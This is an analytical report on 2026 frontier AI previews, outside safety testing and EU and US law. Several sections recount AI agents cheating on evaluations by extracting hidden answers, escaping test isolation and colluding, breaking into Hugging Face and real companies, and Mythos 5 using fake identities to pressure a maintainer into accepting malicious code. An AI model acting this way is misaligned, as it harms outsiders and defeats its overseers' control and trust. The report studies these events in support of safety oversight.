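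Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. A model can reach that level by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and writing working exploits for them without human help. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 one level lower, at "High". In tests on Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and developed parts of exploits but never completed an attack by itself. Astra found two previously unknown flaws and combined them, and OpenAI said it was reporting them to the software's maintainers.

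OpenAI had told Axios in August that it was slowing the release to add safeguards. It trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably and added monitoring that could stop the model from taking unauthorised actions. The monitoring matters even when every user is honest, because agents can take such actions on their own. In an earlier incident, agents that OpenAI was testing with the normal safeguards switched off broke into Hugging Face's systems. The monitoring can also interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI warned that ChatGPT and Codex users might have to review a flagged action, while a flagged task in the API would stop.

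### Gemini 4: Argon, Carbon and Neon

Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September to vetted security experts only. It was Google's most powerful model at the time, and the company was withholding it from the public "for now", according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google gave selected users access to Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October and released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November.

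Only Neon reached the public, and it was a new model rather than Argon with wider access. The seven weeks therefore don't measure how long Google needed to make Argon safe enough for general use.

Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, also reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* that Carbon scored nine points above Argon on its index of general ability. In November it ranked Neon third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. That suggests Neon scored at least as well as Carbon, unless the ranking left Carbon out. If Neon did match Carbon, the public got a model about as capable as Carbon within three weeks. Google may have improved its safeguards in that time, or Neon may have been less dangerous in the areas that worried the company. The index measures only general ability, so it can't show which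 explanation is correct.

| Model | First access in 2026 | First users | General availability | Published tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | at least 20 reported partners | 9 July | safety tests by OpenAI and five outside groups |
| Astra | announced 1 September | small group of testers for the strongest cyber features | later, on paid ChatGPT plans | OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity |
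| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | vetted security experts | withheld "for now" at launch | general ability, by Artificial Analysis |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October | selected users | still restricted when first ranked | general ability, by Artificial Analysis |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | the public | 18 November | general ability, by Artificial Analysis |

### Safety evidence or time for defenders?

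Much of the published safety evidence on GPT-5.6 already existed when the preview began. OpenAI published a system card and METR (2026) published its evaluation that same day. In June OpenAI said it had spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated attacks against the safeguards. It gave roughly the same figure in July, so it either did little more of this testing during the preview or did not update the number.

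METR's evaluation left Sol's abilities uncertain. METR tried to estimate the length of software task that Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. But Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust, and relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI to conclude that Sol could not fully automate AI research. The July version of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) repeated that the measurement was unreliable, so the extra 13 days had not produced a better one.

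Some other outside tests gave clearer results. The UK AI Security Institute found that Sol completed a simulated attack on a company network in seven of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten. Irregular, a security company, used Sol to find previously unknown flaws in real products, including a widely used database system. SecureBio and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI systems, also tested Sol.

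The public learned much less about the US government's tests. OpenAI's published contents list for the GPT-5.5 card includes sections on CAISI's biology and cybersecurity evaluations. The corresponding parts of the GPT-5.6 card cover the work of SecureBio, Irregular and the British institute, but not CAISI's. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). These changes may have made GPT-5.6 safer, but outsiders cannot check this.

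OpenAI also wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards got in the way of legitimate work. At the general launch, it said Sol's cyber safeguards blocked about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, but its launch announcement gave no figure for how much harmless work the safeguards stopped. OpenAI let users retry blocked requests on a weaker model.

A preview this small would miss many such problems anyway. If the safeguards seriously disrupted one organisation in 100 (an invented rate), OpenAI would have only an 18% chance of seeing a case among 20 randomly chosen partners. Trusted partners are not a random sample, and they are unlikely to attack the model unless asked. OpenAI did ask partners to test its defences, which makes the preview more useful than ordinary customer feedback.

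Thirteen days also gave defenders little time. Security researchers commonly allow a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, and customers then have to install the repair. OpenAI thought delaying general release could even hurt defenders, because Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. If that is right, most defenders went without Sol's help for 13 days while a few partners could already use it.

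The GPT-5.6 delay therefore seems to have produced some private testing and some reassurance for officials, but little new public evidence. OpenAI's decision to slow Astra looks better justified because the danger was greater and the company named specific safeguards it had added. However, the evidence that those safeguards work still comes mostly from OpenAI.

### The case against keeping models from the public

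The blog post *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that companies shouldn't delay a public release unless they also slow down development and their own use of the model. The main risk it discusses is that AI systems, or a few people who control them, could take over. A company can use its newest model to build a stronger one before releasing either to the public. If the first model has harmful goals, it may pass them on to its successor. A safety check just before the successor's public release could then be too late, because a sufficiently capable AI might hide the problem or influence the release decision.

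A long delay also leaves the best tools with a few companies and officials, while outside researchers study weaker models and the public has less warning of what is coming. According to the post, early access for selected partners, as in Project Glasswing, loses most of the benefits of a public release, and long gaps between public releases could lead to sudden jumps in ability that society would be less prepared for.

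Some evidence supports the concern about internal use. While OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 internally, its active researchers generated more than twice as much text per day as they ever had with GPT-5.5. This shows heavy use of a model that nobody else could yet buy, though it doesn't prove that their research went twice as fast. The break-in at Hugging Face involved an unreleased model, so keeping a model from the public does not prevent every kind of harm.

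A restriction on one company's model also works only for as long as competitors need to catch up, and for less time if one of them publishes weights. By 26 June OpenAI had a model that scored 73.5% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, nearly matching Mythos Preview's 74.2%. The public could use OpenAI's model, with safeguards, from 9 July, 13 weeks after Anthropic announced that it was withholding Mythos Preview.

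Public release can also help competitors catch up, because they can use a strong model in their own research or train on its answers. The post calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of releasing models openly. Its recommendation is based on a guess that the benefits are larger.

The best reply is that some misuse could do serious harm before society has time to adapt. The post accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the near term, and that a lasting gap between private and public models might keep defenders ahead of attackers. But keeping that gap would be expensive and require every leading developer to cooperate. The post also judges the risk of catastrophe from models like Mythos to be quite low, a judgment that gives little weight to smaller but still serious harms, such as an attack on a hospital's computers.

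The objection is much stronger against restrictions that last for months than against a two-week preview. Limiting only particular abilities, as OpenAI did with Astra, also partly answers it, because the public and outside researchers can still use most of the model. This works better for biology than for cybersecurity, since refusing dangerous biology requests affects fewer legitimate users than refusing to write exploits.

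None of this covers use of the models inside the company. The government's framework partly addresses that by limiting employees' access during the review, but officials have encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. By then, staff may have been using earlier versions for months.

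## Outside testers: what access they get, and the incidents of 2026

Before a launch, developers often let a few outside specialists test a model, usually through an API and often with its safeguards off. This external evaluation is a very small research release. The testers are trying to prevent harm, but in July 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each found that models in cybersecurity tests had attacked real organisations or people.

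### What a tester needs

Testers need both a version of the model without safeguards, to measure its abilities, and the version customers will get, to test the safeguards. They also need enough computing power, because a tester with a small budget can easily underestimate a model like Claude Mythos Preview.

Testers should also know how the developer trained the model. Many of them read its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, for signs of dishonesty. If the developer has trained the model on that text, the model may have learned to hide its real reasoning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company accidentally did such training in a fraction of its training runs. An outsider with only API access could hardly have discovered this.

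*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) examined six developers and found that researchers often could not get base models (versions without the later training that makes them behave like assistants) or study the filters separately. Leading developers kept their training data private for legal, reputational and competitive reasons.

Finally, testers need the freedom to publish criticism, preferably agreed in writing before they see any results. METR (2026) published criticism of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, though it was reviewing the report, not testing the model. It found weak reasoning in several places and some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR also thought the model might have behaved better because it recognised the tests.

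### Testing against a launch date

A company usually finishes a model shortly before it wants to sell it, and each extra week of testing delays revenue and helps competitors. If testers start earlier, they get an unfinished version that may behave differently from the final one.

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected testing periods from developers' system cards and testers' reports. The blogger used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and spot-checked the results. The table gives some of them.

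| Model | Launch | Tester | Testing period |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
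| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The Partnership on AI's guidance asks frontier developers to give testers enough time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods. AEF-1, a standard for external evaluations, says that substantially new systems often need that long. METR had about 15 business days to test GPT-5, and AISI had 3 to test Opus 4.6.

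These cases may not be typical, because developers often don't disclose how long testers had. SecureBio had about three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra this autumn, which is encouraging, but it is only one example.

Short testing periods also limit what testers can learn. Apollo Research got its first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January, 12 days before the launch, and a second version two days later. It decided not to give a formal assessment because developing the experiments it needed would have taken a significant amount of time. Some tests are also slow. In the cases Anthropic investigated this summer, each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours. A tester with three days could run many of these at once, but only two of the longest in a row, which leaves little chance to follow up a surprising result.

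### Researchers the company did not invite

Harrington and Vermeulen distinguish researchers whom a developer authorises from independent researchers. Companies tend to invite testers to study risks that the company already considers important, and they may favour research that is less threatening to their business. Independent researchers can choose other subjects, such as bias or harm to vulnerable users, and can keep working after the launch.

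An independent researcher usually has the same account and terms of service as any other customer, and a safety test can look like misuse. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers may suspend or close researchers' accounts and that few developers had adequate appeals processes. Researchers may also fear being sued for breaking the terms or bypassing safeguards, which can discourage research even if no company sues.

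*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed two protections for researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance, so the company would not have to choose them all itself.

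One objection is that criminals would call themselves researchers. Requiring approval in advance partly addresses this, and a company could still close the account of anyone who harmed real people. But an approved researcher can act as Yannic Kilcher did, so the provider should keep monitoring people after approving them.

Harrington and Vermeulen also recommended cheaper API access, faster appeals for researchers, and clear notice when a model changes. Their most ambitious idea was an access programme run by an independent intermediary, similar to the review board Liang and colleagues had proposed two years earlier. They thought long-term goals like this would probably need government action.

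A safe harbour protects researchers from the company whose model they study, but it would not protect them from a third party whose computers the model broke into during a test.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an internal test of hacking skills. Most of the activity came from an internal-only research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran many copies of the model as agents, with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents off the internet and separate from each other, but they got around both restrictions and began working together.

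In July the agents broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. They also took control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI says its products and customer data were unaffected.

The agents were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Most agents had already obtained the answer by cheating, but they kept going because they expected the scoring system to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

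OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet. In early July, the agents caused an outage, but the people leading the response did not realise how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI restarted the tests, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own models on 20 July.

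OpenAI then locked away the research model's weights, delayed some training, isolated its tests more strictly and put more computing power into monitoring. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report. These models had no outside users, so rules that apply only when a company releases a model would not have covered the test.

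### The cases Anthropic found in its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 past test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets in test networks from Irregular, a security company. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

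In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It took credentials and accessed several hundred rows of data, and it continued even after identifying the company as real. In another case, Mythos 5 published malicious software, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. It then used stolen credentials to get into a security company. A research model broke into a third company but stopped after identifying the target as real. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the attack.

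Anthropic found a fourth case in August while gathering records for METR. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in January an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible. It tried to end the task eight times, but a fault in the test software kept it running. It then got into an outsider's computer and read one person's private information. After this discovery, Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no other case of similar severity.

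In July Anthropic called the first three cases closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, mainly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September Anthropic admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote. When its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model usually kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. They concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The research model kept attacking in most replays of its case, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

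Anthropic deserves credit for correcting its account, but the change also shows why a company shouldn't be the only investigator of its own models. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR gets at least eight weeks, access to records from outside the period of the incidents, and permission for employees to share confidential information. That is much better access than most testers get before a launch.

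### Mythos 5 and a real software project

AISI designed its tests to show what a capable attacker could do with a model. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff deliberately gave the models internet access and turned off the developers' cybersecurity filters. They tested seven models in 122 runs. In ten of those runs, models took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

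In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. Security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour started, and stopped the tests within about an hour.

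The test's design was partly to blame. Faulty instructions sometimes made the task look impossible unless the model went beyond its limits. But Mythos 5 also went beyond them in runs where it had everything it needed. AISI hadn't told the models to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary for models with safety training.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the behaviour in simulated versions of the test. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It also gave bad reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. Other companies' models showed similar problems, though less prominently. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if a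 model appears to think it is in a simulation.

AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and could resume most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly.

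### Why having few users did not help

Stricter vetting would not have prevented these incidents, because the testers were specialists with good reasons for using the models, and nobody intended harm. The testers had removed many of the safeguards on purpose. Limiting access to a small group of well-meaning users is therefore not enough to make it safe when the model itself can act on other people's computers.

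The number of users is also a poor guide to how often something will go wrong, since a few testers can run a model thousands of times. Anthropic's first three cases involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At AISI, models went out of bounds in about one run in 12. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access in every run. But even at the lower rate, 100,000 runs would include about four such runs.

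Anthropic now asks organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to keep the test environment off the internet by default. It also asks them to let the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test, confirm that the task has a solution, state clearly what is off limits, and monitor the model as it works. These practices address most of the faults behind the incidents, but they take time, so a tester with a one-week slot will have less of it left for testing. Developers could avoid this by starting the agreed testing period only once the environment is ready.

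Anthropic is preparing similar practices for organisations that use Mythos 5 without cybersecurity safeguards. This makes sense because a company that pays to use Mythos on its own software could have the same kind of accident as a tester. However, California's frontier model law does not count access given mainly for evaluation as deployment.

### Who controls what outsiders learn

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating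 with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. Evaluators rely on a company's staff to tell them where to look, though the company also needs to protect secrets, including details that would help attackers. The three researchers warned in a letter that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Written permission like that Anthropic gave its employees for METR's investigation would make such disputes less likely.

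A company can also keep a tester out altogether. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to demand a model and depends on companies' goodwill. According to Muncaster, the Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI before the model's release. Liam Byrne, a British MP, responded that Britain cannot lead on AI security if its institute can't test the most advanced models before release. AISI's riskiest cybersecurity tests were still on hold at the time, which may partly explain the decision, but AISI also tests for other dangers.

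In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a law requiring outside testing of frontier models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also proposed placing evaluators inside the companies, letting the government block risky training, and making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Evaluators inside a company could examine models that it never plans to release, such as the one that attacked Hugging Face. The wait would give them at least twice as long as the 20 business days in the European code.

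Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic could afford the tests more easily than a small competitor could. But the plan is aimed at frontier developers and would slow Anthropic down too, so the objection seems stronger against badly drafted rules than against compulsory testing. The AI Security Institute, by contrast, said in October that it wanted to develop best practice with the industry and was not seeking to impose requirements.

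Compulsory testing would also need rules about who chooses the testers, how long they get and what they can publish. Otherwise a company could comply by hiring a friendly firm, giving it three days with the model and keeping the results private.

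## How European and American law draws the line

Amodei's proposal would make outside testing compulsory for frontier models. European and American laws already impose some duties on developers, but most of these begin only once a developer releases a model, so the definition of a release is important. The European Union's AI Act applies to models that developers have "placed on the market". Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required reports on models that developers "deploy". New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Unlike the Partnership on AI's guidance, these laws do not let developers choose their own category.

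### Research and the market in the AI Act

The AI Act has duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as chatbots and image generators. Three provisions keep research outside them:

- Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".
- Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model reaches the market or goes into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.
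- Article 3(63) leaves models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market out of the definition of a general-purpose model.

Article 2(6) depends on purpose, so it could exempt a model for as long as people use it only for science. But science must be the model's "sole" purpose, and a company whose research feeds into its products would have trouble meeting that requirement. Articles 2(8) and 3(63) exempt a model only until it reaches the market.

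Under Article 3(10), a developer makes a model available on the market by supplying it for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity". The supply can be free, so giving a chatbot away does not exempt a company from the Act. The definition sets no minimum number of users, so the first supply is enough.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives examples of what counts, including an API, a public download and a copy on a customer's own computers. The Commission also counts some models used only internally, if a company needs them to provide a product or service to others, or if their use affects people's rights in the EU. Apollo Research argues that internal use can bring a model under the Act, and Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume otherwise.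 The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", which brings further duties. The American laws start at 10^26. A thousand chips that each do 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach 10^23 in about three days, 10^25 in nine and a half months and 10^26 in eight years.

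The Commission changed the lowest threshold after a consultation. Several of its earlier examples were models that academic groups and non-profits had trained with less computing power, purely for research. The Commission decided that such models were not typical of those the Act should cover, so the threshold works partly as another research exemption.

It also leaves a gap in biology. Evo 2 and AlphaFold 3 probably fall outside these duties, however much computing power their developers used, because they don't generate ordinary language. GPT-Rosalind is a language model, so it isn't excluded for that reason.

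### Why research-only licences lose the open-source exemption

The AI Act has a separate exemption for open-source models that have reached the market. Their developers don't have to keep technical documentation for regulators, provide documentation to companies that build on the model, or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because publishing weights reveals little about either. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

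To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A research-only licence fails because it forbids commercial use. The exemption exists partly because open models help companies innovate and grow, and a company can't build a product on a model licensed only for research.

The Commission also rejects licences that ban redistribution, as Stable Diffusion's first terms did, and licences that require extra permission above a certain number of users. Llama 2's special terms for the largest firms would probably fail for that second reason. A developer can still verify users' identities, and can ban particularly dangerous uses if the ban is proportionate and doesn't unfairly target certain groups.

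Oddly, a university that licenses its model only to scientists as a precaution may have to do more paperwork than one that gives the model to everybody. But the restricted licence is also evidence that the model exists solely for scientific research, which could exempt it from the Act under Article 2(6). It is unclear how a court would weigh this.

People who modify someone else's model usually have no obligations under these provisions. The Commission treats them as providers of a new model only if they use more than about a third of the computing power that went into the original. Yannic Kilcher's retraining of GPT-J would almost certainly have fallen far below that threshold.

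### What applies in December 2026

*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) gives the current European timetable. The table combines it with the dates in the guidelines and the American laws.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act duties for newly released general-purpose models |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 |
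| 2 August 2026 | EU enforcement of those duties, and a duty to tell chatbot users they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | EU bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act |
| 2 August 2027 | deadline for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | main EU rules for high-risk AI systems, after a postponement |

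A developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission's AI Office can now demand information, test a model itself, require changes and order its withdrawal from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A withdrawal order would work well against a hosted service but would not remove weights that people have already downloaded.

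The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their models broke into outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

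### When a test escapes

The investigation raises a difficult question about Article 2(8) because the models attacked real computers during tests. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google reported a similar case in September, in which a Gemini model got into three companies' systems.

Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the Hugging Face break-in probably falls outside the EU AI Act's reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before release. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report it, but that companies may not have to report similar incidents in the future.

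Article 2(8) doesn't protect real-world testing, but it's unclear whether a test that reaches the real world by accident counts as real-world testing. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and lawyers are debating whether to update the law.

The Commission's guidelines offer some support for a broad reading. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with its main training run, and expects developers to manage systemic risks from then on. A company may have to notify the Commission before training ends. But these duties apply to a "provider", who by definition places a model on the market. A company that builds a model purely for internal experiments and never supplies it to anyone may therefore have no duties for that model, even if the model is more dangerous than anything the company sells.

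### California's SB 53

Under California law, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets a third party use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software, whether or not the release is commercial. The statutory definitions, reproduced by CounselStack, exclude access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". The exception is sensible because otherwise a developer would have to publish its report before outsiders had done the tests the report was supposed to describe.

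Developers must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model (DLA Piper, 2025). The report covers basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They don't have to use outside evaluators, so a company could comply by disclosing that it used none.

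SB 53's deadline would still have helped in the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the law had been in force and the model had passed the computing threshold, Google would have had to publish a report on the day it released the model, whether or not it called the model experimental. But a report as thin as Google's first model card might have been enough.

A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later training by the developer. A large developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Such a developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

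The framework must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Large developers send summaries of their assessments of internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. These rules address one of the main objections to limited previews, that companies may use powerful models themselves for months before anyone outside sees them.

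The law's weakness is that a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", but a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If a frontier model's weights leaked as LLaMA's did, the developer might not have to report the leak until someone was hurt, and by then the weights would have been widely copied.

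The Hugging Face break-in would not obviously qualify either, since nobody is known to have been injured. An incident can also count if a model deceives its developer to subvert controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs during a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents got around the company's restrictions during a hacking test, so lawyers could argue over whether they used deception and what the test was designed to provoke.

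### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*. The amendments brought the act much closer to California's law. Both laws use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and require transparency reports from frontier developers and a published safety framework from large ones.

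New York will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) says the public won't be able to obtain these reports under the state's public records law. This may make companies more candid, but outside researchers will learn less. Large developers must register by 1 January through a website that opened in November. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the maximum fines as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has passed its own frontier AI law, which also takes effect in 2027.

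The RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, but SB 53 does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* says the exemption also covers the Empire AI consortium, a shared computing project for research in New York.

For now the exemption probably makes little difference, because hardly any university could afford to train a model with 10^26 operations. It might matter if a university and a company trained a frontier model together, since it is unclear whether the company would still have duties when the university published the model. The exemption doesn't appear to cover independent research organisations such as the Arc Institute, which released Evo 2.

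An earlier version of the Act covered smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model, but the final version leaves them out. This will spare many small developers from the Act's requirements, although such a model could inherit some of the larger one's dangerous abilities.

### Three invented releases

Suppose a European university trains a language model with 10^24 operations and publishes the weights alongside a paper, under a research-only licence. An American company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and gives 50 paying partners hosted access to look for flaws in their own software. Some partners are in the EU and New York. The company later offers the model to everyone as a free chatbot and calls it a research preview.

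| Release | AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| University's research-only weights | unclear; if covered, full documentation but no systemic-risk duties | not covered, at 1% of the threshold | not covered, at 1% of the threshold |
| Frontier model for 50 paying partners | covered, with systemic-risk duties | covered; report due when access begins | probably the same as California |
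| Free public "research preview" | covered, with systemic-risk duties; users must know they are dealing with AI | covered; report due when access begins | probably the same as California |

The university's position in Europe is the hardest to determine. A single upload to accompany a paper doesn't look much like commercial activity, and the research-only licence supports the university's claim that its purpose is purely scientific. If the university also sold licences to companies, the release would look much more commercial. The Commission wants such questions decided case by case, which gives little guidance to a researcher deciding whether to publish.

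The company can't avoid the AI Act by calling its partners' work "defensive research", since it is selling them a service and they are protecting their own businesses. If the company had no partners in the EU, the Act might not apply yet. But if a partner elsewhere built the model into a product sold in Europe, the company would normally become responsible for the model, unless it had clearly ruled out any use there.

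In California, the company's best argument would be that its partners were evaluating the model, but this fails because here they are evaluating their own software. A real preview can have mixed purposes. In GPT-5.6's, for example, OpenAI also asked its partners to test the model's defences. The answer would then depend on the "primary purpose", and the definition does not specify whether the developer's purpose or the partners' matters more. A company that launches a chatbot to millions of people would find it hard to argue that evaluation was its main reason for giving them access, even if it claimed to be collecting feedback.

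A fourth case would be even harder under California's law. Suppose the company sent the weights of its frontier model to 1,000 approved scientists so that they could study how it works. If this counts as "evaluating" the model, as it arguably does, the company would not have deployed it and would owe no transparency report. The exception does not distinguish between hosted access and access to weights. That seems a serious oversight, since Meta shared LLaMA's weights in much this way before they leaked, though a large developer's framework would still have to address catastrophic risks.

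### Are research exemptions a loophole?

Research exemptions have a strong practical justification, because a university group usually has no compliance department and may stop publishing if every model requires legal advice. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that the European exclusions are already too narrow, because researchers routinely put models on GitHub or Hugging Face with their papers and could be liable for doing so. According to its preamble, the Act is not meant to interfere with scientific research. If researchers withheld their models in response, other scientists would face the same problem they had with AlphaFold 3.

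Safety researchers also need some freedom to make unsafe models, as OpenAI's staff did when they deliberately made a dangerous version of gpt-oss. Requiring a product's safeguards on that version would make no sense, as long as the staff kept it secure.

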